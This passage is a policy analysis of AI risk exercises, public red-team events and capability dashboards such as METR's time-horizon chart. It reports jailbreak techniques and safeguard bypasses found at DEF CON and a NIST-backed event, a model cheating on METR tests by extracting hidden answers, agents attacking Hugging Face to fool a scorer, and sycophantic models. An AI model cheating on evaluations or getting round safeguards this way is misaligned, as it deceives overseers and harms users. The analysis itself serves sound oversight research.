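RAND held a second event on biological attack in January 2026, working with the organisation Helena to bring 22 experts to Washington for two days. In *Five Things*, the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) called it a tabletop exercise and listed three scenarios: a pandemic from an engineered virus, a fungus released against agriculture, and bacteria used to attack infrastructure. RAND calls it a mitigations workshop because small teams designed defenses instead of playing out a crisis. One proposal, BioTrust, would centrally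 check the identity of anyone buying biological materials.

*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams also drew up preliminary plans specifying who would be responsible for what. Such plans are more useful to decision makers than a list of concerns, but there is no public sign yet that anyone has accepted those responsibilities.

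Robot Insurgency mainly led to more exercises. Smith and colleagues planned to rerun it with some of the capabilities players had asked for, to see which helped. The exercise also reached few people in government directly. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and one of the four groups included just one such player.

### Whether exercises change minds

According to PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, senior decision makers often rely on lessons from games they have played and find them more persuasive than laboratory models. There is little experimental evidence for this, and most of it comes from medicine.

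One small study shows why participants' praise is a poor measure of learning. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, the average confidence of 18 trainee doctors rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale after the exercise, and all 13 who answered a later survey called it effective. But the trainees' scores on a knowledge test barely changed, going from 63 to 64 percent. With so few respondents, the exercise may have taught something that the study was too small to detect.

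A tabletop program for nurses significantly raised their average knowledge score, according to *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*. The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* cites two studies in which tabletop exercises changed attitudes significantly and two in which they made little difference.

Random assignment gives stronger evidence. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 college students either to play *Defcon*, a computer game about nuclear war, or to read an article. The two groups' attitudes then differed significantly on three pairs of questions. So a game can affect students differently from a text, at least on some questions. Unlike a tabletop exercise, though, a computer game has no facilitator and no colleagues to persuade.

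The closest evidence on AI comes from an event without role play. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that this risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. The audience was already very worried before the event. The study had no comparison group and can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones.

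All these results concern what people knew or believed, not what their organisations did later. The history of pandemic exercises is discouraging about whether organisations act on what they learn. Dougherty writes in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several prominent exercises before Covid predicted both the course of events and the obstacles the government would face, but did not guide its response.

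### Learning the scenario writer's assumptions

RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how such a risk would arise. A player may go home believing that a rogue AI is more likely than before. Bayes' rule shows why the exercise alone does not justify this:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of this scenario if rogue AI is likely ÷ chance of this scenario if rogue AI is unlikely)

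RAND would have announced the rogue agents in the second turn whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same. Well-informed people chose the subject, which may be slight evidence that the danger is real, but playing through their story adds no further evidence. Real test results in the expert's briefing could legitimately change a player's mind, and so could the other players' behavior if the question is how a government would respond.

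The same problem affects the people who run the games. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising say their experience made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. But they also designed the game and decided the outcomes of players' moves, and they admit to "pushing narratives in particular directions". Players made their own choices, so the games are some evidence of how people behave in a race. Yet in at least 25 of the 43 games, most players already worked on AI or were training to do so, and the facilitators' list of client types has no category for governments. The facilitators said a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants was forthcoming.

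Some distortion is deliberate. PolicyEd notes that organisations have changed a game's rules to get a different outcome and leaked the results when that helped their cause.

RAND could measure how much the scenario writers' choices influence players. It could give every group the same first turn, then tell half the groups that China was behind the attack and the other half that a rogue AI was. Before and after the exercise, players would estimate the probability of each kind of attack in the next five years. If each group raised its estimate only for the culprit in its own version, the players would be picking up the writers' choice of culprit. RAND assembled ten groups for its biology scenario, so such a trial would be feasible but small.

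### The DEF CON event of August 2023

Public red-team events avoid this problem to some extent because participants test real models. The largest took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House had announced the event in May and helped design it.

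The results came out in early April 2024, nearly eight months later. Participants had submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*. Judges accepted 76 percent of those meant to produce bad math and 61 percent of those meant to produce false geography, but only 20 percent of those meant to get a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. Building a false claim into the question worked much better. When one participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, a chatbot described Qatar's large iron reserves, though the country is not a significant producer.

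These percentages do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because participants held more than 17,000 conversations and submitted only about one attempt for every six, presumably the most promising. The data also did not identify which company's model produced each answer, so a regulator could learn about chatbots in general but not which one to worry about. According to the report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra filters. People from Google and Cohere, which both had models in the test, helped write the report, though its writers described their analysis as independent.

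Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House science office that the event's organisers would publish a full report, try to open the data to approved researchers, and give the data to the companies so they could improve their models. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that the organisers had shared information with that office and the Congressional AI Caucus by the end of August 2023. Corporate partners saw the report before publication.

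No company appears to have publicly named a change it made because of the event. The report warned that models tended to agree with users who spoke with authority, even when the users were wrong. A year later, OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy in its launch process when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Deferring to authority and flattering users are different faults, but they are similar enough to suggest that the warning had not reached the people who designed OpenAI's launch tests, or had not persuaded them.

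The White House's use of the event looks partly symbolic. While the organisers were still analysing the results, Mislove wrote that the event had demonstrated the value of outside red teaming. The administration had already obtained promises of outside testing from AI companies, and that October, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to report their red-team results to the government. DEF CON did show that an event on this scale was possible. But the report came out five months after the order, so its findings about chatbots can hardly have influenced it.

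Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that the public gets to test finished systems but has no say in systems still under development. They also thought these events teach people how AI fails, which may be a more realistic aim than changing a company's product.

### The report that never came out

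In 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and NIST, the US standards agency, ran a smaller event with a more specific purpose. It began with an online contest in September and October, open to anyone in the US aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event on October 24 to 26, held alongside CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four organisations had submitted AI products for testing.

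The testers were to look for weaknesses in the products and judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's list of generative AI risks, was a useful guide for red teaming. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation of August 2025, reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

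The report never appeared, as a participant who helped write it confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which places this in January 2025. The reason is less certain. Several people told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under Biden, so the change of president may have been only the last obstacle. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

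CISA published its playbook six days before the inauguration, so the transition did not stop every AI document. The playbook, which CISA had been promising since June, dealt with security incidents, while NIST's risk list also covered misinformation, a topic the new administration later wanted to remove from NIST's guidance. In July 2025, the administration's AI plan nevertheless called for the kind of red teaming that the unpublished report describes.

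| Intended recipient | DEF CON, 2023 | NIST-backed event, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with products in the test | Saw the report before publication | Sent representatives to the event; no public confirmation that they got the report |
| Government | Received early information in August 2023 | NIST was a partner; no public sign that it acted on the findings |
| Researchers | Can use a partly public dataset | No data released |
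| Public | Got a report after nearly eight months | Learned the main results from the press ten months later |

The missing report most harmed people who had not attended the event. Company representatives were there and could have taken notes on their own products' failures, but other developers could not check whether their models had the same weakness in Gujarati. In a short 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues described how the event worked, but they included none of the 139 findings and called the government partner "undisclosed".

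Kennedy and colleagues report a better outcome from an exercise they ran with Singapore's government in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages. It produced data for building new tests and identified areas for further work, which they say the government is pursuing. One of them works for the Singaporean agency involved, so they should know what followed, but they are also reporting on the success of their own exercise.

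Other American events have had narrower aims. In 2024, DEF CON's organisers had participants practise reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). According to NIST, CAISI, the government's AI testing office, worked with the company Gray Swan on a competition, helped design the analysis and arranged to receive the data for its own security tests. An agency that has already planned how to use the results is less likely to ignore them.

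### What the events cost

The totals below assume eight-hour days for the longer events, and that RAND's biology sessions lasted the usual two hours.

| Event | People | Time each | Total time | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency, four runs | 50 | 2 hours | 100 hours | Report on the players' reasoning |
| RAND, biology, ten runs | 119 | 2 hours | About 240 hours | Report on the players' priorities |
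| CISA, first exercise | Over 50 | 4 hours | Over 200 hours | Playbook, after a second exercise |
| RAND and Helena, workshop | 22 | 2 days | About 350 hours | Proceedings with draft plans |
| DEF CON | 2,244 | Varied | Unknown | Report and dataset |
| NIST-backed event, in person | About 40 | 2 days | About 640 hours | Short paper by the organisers |

Attending an exercise can take an official less time than reading a long report in full. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview runs to almost 250 pages, which would take more than eight hours to read at two minutes a page. It is harder to get a dozen busy people into one room at the same time, and RAND scheduled its exercises only for dates when it was confident that at least ten would attend. A written report can reach thousands of readers for the same effort, even if most only skim it.

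Public events take far less of senior people's time because volunteers do the testing, but the organisers then have to analyse thousands of conversations. At DEF CON, the analysis took much longer than the event, and by the time it was finished, officials had moved on to writing rules.

Exercises are also less well documented than the table suggests, because it includes only events that somebody wrote about. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in their standard record form for only 17 of 43 games. To draw lessons from the other 26, they relied largely on memory and a few reports they had written for clients.

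## Dashboards, charts and running indicators

A dashboard is a regularly updated display of a few indicators. It makes record-keeping easier than a game does, because each update leaves a dated reading to compare with the last. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, filled in their record form for fewer than half of their games. The best-known dashboard in AI is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of task a model can complete against the model's release date. Forecasters, campaigners, journalists and staff at the US Federal Reserve have all used the chart, but it is much harder to find a decision that anyone made because of it.

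### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, is rated at eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

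A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three programmers finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours. Failed attempts don't count. AI agents then try each task several times, software marks each run as a success or a failure, and the researchers fit a curve for each model:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

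Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve then predicts these results:

| Task length for a human | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A manager who needs the model to succeed 80 percent of the time can give it only tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Real models showed a similar gap, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

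The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. People often mistake it for how long a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than humans. The humans are also new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a two-hour task in METR's sense may take an experienced employee a few minutes.

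From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

### The November 2026 update

METR added models to the chart one by one until May 8, 2026, when it added the last, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. With that addition, METR posted a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models had become too good for the existing tasks, and METR had few longer tasks.

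*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new and harder set of tasks on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The title of METR's own report also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

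One difficulty is the amount of skilled work needed to time people on long tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than METR used for its whole original study. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

The other difficulty is that much research work has no answer that software can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar" and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar".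 But METR has too few such tasks to derive a trend from these ratings.

The pace at which horizons grow matters more to a government than the latest reading. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, by extending the older trend of one doubling every seven months. A horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at that rate, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The two trends are based on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a ministry that based its plans on the 2025 forecast might now have much less time than it expected.

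### Who has used the chart, and for what

The clearest example of government use is a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), which reproduces METR's series as a table of models and task durations. This use is conceptual, because economists can follow AI progress with the table but no interest rate or bank rule depends on it.

The chart has also reached officials indirectly. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for a general audience, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. RAND Europe and its partners based their exercises for senior officials on that report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who says many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark.

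Forecasters have changed specific numbers because of METR's time-horizon estimates. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long humans need for them instead of measuring it.

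Campaigners use the chart to support calls for slower AI development. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped bring about such advocacy, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Bengio's use of the chart, at least, was partly symbolic, because it gave him a better argument for a position he already held. In 2023, two years before the chart existed, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

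There appears to be no public case of instrumental use, in which a reading on the chart changed a release, a safeguard or a law. Even METR's work for companies has moved away from the chart. METR (2026) used five separate tasks to review Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The chart was also out of date when it might have mattered most. METR added no new readings to it between May and November 2026. In that time President Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI found Astra to be Critical and cancelled its successor. METR has never promised full coverage. It has limited staff, and a single evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

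### Company pages, trend reports and grades

OpenAI's first plan for a dashboard tied a model's ratings to limits on its deployment and development. The trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included a scorecard that rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each area had one rating before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. The company planned to repeat the tests often, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubled.

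In practice, OpenAI mostly published the scorecard with new models, so it was more like a page of a system card than a running display. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in every other category. The 2025 framework dropped the persuasion category and the two lower levels, and replaced the scorecard with the Capabilities Report.

In May 2025, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page meant to show how its models perform both at launch and afterwards. The first version covered harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. It did not measure sycophancy, although OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update for that fault two weeks earlier. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs them and decides when to update the page, and no rule requires it to act on a bad score.

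The UK's AISI has less reason to make the models look good. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over about two years. Models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly one in ten around the start of 2024. AISI's testers had also found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A minister who saw only the capability trend would miss this increase, which suggests that investment in safeguards can work. AISI has no power to block a release, so its findings don't oblige the company or the British government to act.

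The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies instead of models. Its staff gather evidence on a few dozen indicators, and a panel of outside experts uses that evidence to assign letter grades. The comparison of uplift trials in July 2025 was one of those indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade that summer, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans.

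| Display | Who updates it | What prompts an update | Does any level oblige someone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon chart | METR | A new measurement, when staff have time | No |
| OpenAI's 2023 scorecard | OpenAI | New models and large increases in computing power | Yes, under the company's own policy |
| OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub | OpenAI | OpenAI's own choice | No |
| AISI's trends report | A government institute | A new edition | No |
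| Future of Life Institute's index | A campaign group and its expert panel | A new edition, twice in 2025 | No |

A letter grade is easier to remember than a curve, and a chief executive may dislike being ranked below a competitor. But a grade combines judgments of very different things, so a company could raise its average by publishing a whistleblowing policy while its models became harder to control. People who disagree with the institute's views on what AI companies should do may also put less weight on its grades.

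### What research on dashboards has found

The simplest test of a dashboard is whether people work better when they regularly see figures on their own performance. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 140 randomized trials of this in health care, where doctors have worked with running indicators much longer than AI officials have. Typically, the share of cases in which staff followed recommended practice rose by about 4 percentage points. Feedback seemed to work better when it was repeated and included a target and a plan for reaching it. METR's chart appears repeatedly but includes neither a target nor a plan.

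Frequent warnings can also lose their effect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one that appeared during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so some of the effect may come from sicker patients, whose visits produce more reminders and leave less time to read them.

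AI watchers receive a similar stream. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described the tech world as seeming to hang on each update to METR's graph, and the mood after the latest one as panicked. But on an exponential trend, nearly every leading model sets a record. If each record is presented as alarming, officials may start to ignore them all, including one that departs from the trend. Officials would more easily notice that departure if each update stated the value expected from the trend and how far the new reading was from it.

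The way a chart is drawn also affects what people learn from it. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,000 Americans saw the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. When asked which of two weeks had the larger increase in deaths, 84 percent of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with only 41 percent of those who saw the logarithmic one. People share METR's chart in both forms. On a linear scale, the latest models seem to rise suddenly from almost nothing, while on a logarithmic scale progress looks steady. A briefing for legislators should probably include both versions and explain the difference.

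The most worrying evidence concerns indicators that become targets. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons in the early 1990s. Surgeons could improve their rates by providing better care, but avoiding difficult patients was easier. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients in other states, before and after the death rates were published. It found that surgeons shifted operations towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes.

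AI companies can raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could do this without meaning to. It also argues that much of the 2025 debate over the chart rested on only 14 tasks. The problem goes beyond METR, because companies train models on the kind of task that software can mark. METR (2026) concedes in a January note on the measure's limitations that it is hard to build such tests without overestimating how models perform in real work.

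*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some evidence of a gap. It compares extrapolations from the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's tasks. The time horizons at 80 percent success on those tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam, an investor, derived the longer figures from another index of model scores, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from the chart than against METR's measurements. But OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

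### What a single point leaves out

Few people who repeat a reading mention how uncertain it is. METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Federal Reserve's table lists the figure as 11.98 hours, with a note that the intervals are not shown. A reader would reasonably assume from the two decimal places that the estimate was accurate to within a minute or so.

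The readings also change when the method does. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The Federal Reserve's table, which uses later METR data, lists it at about 3 hours and 23 minutes, nearly 50 percent longer. In between, METR had added tasks and corrected a calculation error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a reading of 12 hours could correspond to a true horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

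Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needed to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Test quality is just as easy to miss on a chart. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs, but a single point on the chart could not show this or the cheating itself. The cheating arguably mattered more for safety than the time horizon did. A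 month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to fool an automated scorer.

A dashboard also covers only what its makers chose to measure. In April 2025, all of OpenAI's numbers on its GPT-4o update were favorable because none of them measured flattery. A running display can make that mistake last longer, since its makers have good reason to keep the same indicators from year to year to preserve the trend.

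### The case for watching a trend

A dashboard also shows the trend better than any single report does. Many errors in METR's measurements affect all the models alike. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon is too long, but the growth rate stays about the same. ErnestScribbler varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. METR wrote in January that the slope of the long-run trend is one of the most important numbers to estimate, and that there is little point in worrying about whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

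A public series also lets people who disagree argue over the same data. METR publishes its code and most of its data, so Nguyen and Fithian could test a better curve and ErnestScribbler could rerun the calculations without asking permission. Outsiders cannot do the same with METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the key evidence.

Defenders of the chart can fairly argue that an indicator should not be judged by the decisions it triggers. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, compares it to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that begins in 1958. That curve established that the gas was accumulating, which gave later negotiators a starting point, though it never obliged a government to act. A legislator who already expects AI abilities to double every few months may take the next alarming test result more seriously,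 or fund an institute like AISI before there is a crisis. Weiss's view that officials use research more to understand problems than to solve them supports this defence, and so does the fact that Vance and his colleagues were unprepared for Mythos. Some officials had predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI progress would level off, although the chart was already public and pointed the other way.

That example also shows the limit of the defence, because the officials who most needed the chart either had not seen it or did not believe it. The comparison with climate is not entirely encouraging either, because governments did not agree on a treaty until 1992, 34 years after the measurements began. At the November rate, AI time horizons would double more than 100 times in 34 years.

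Using the chart as an automatic trigger would be faster but would create other problems. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, could have been above or below that threshold. Companies would also have a new reason to make a model look weaker in METR's tests, whereas they are usually tempted to make it look stronger. It would be safer to use the trend to schedule closer inspections. For example, a regulator could require a full outside evaluation each time the best horizon doubled, and base any decision about a model on that evaluation. At the November pace, this would mean three or four evaluations a year.
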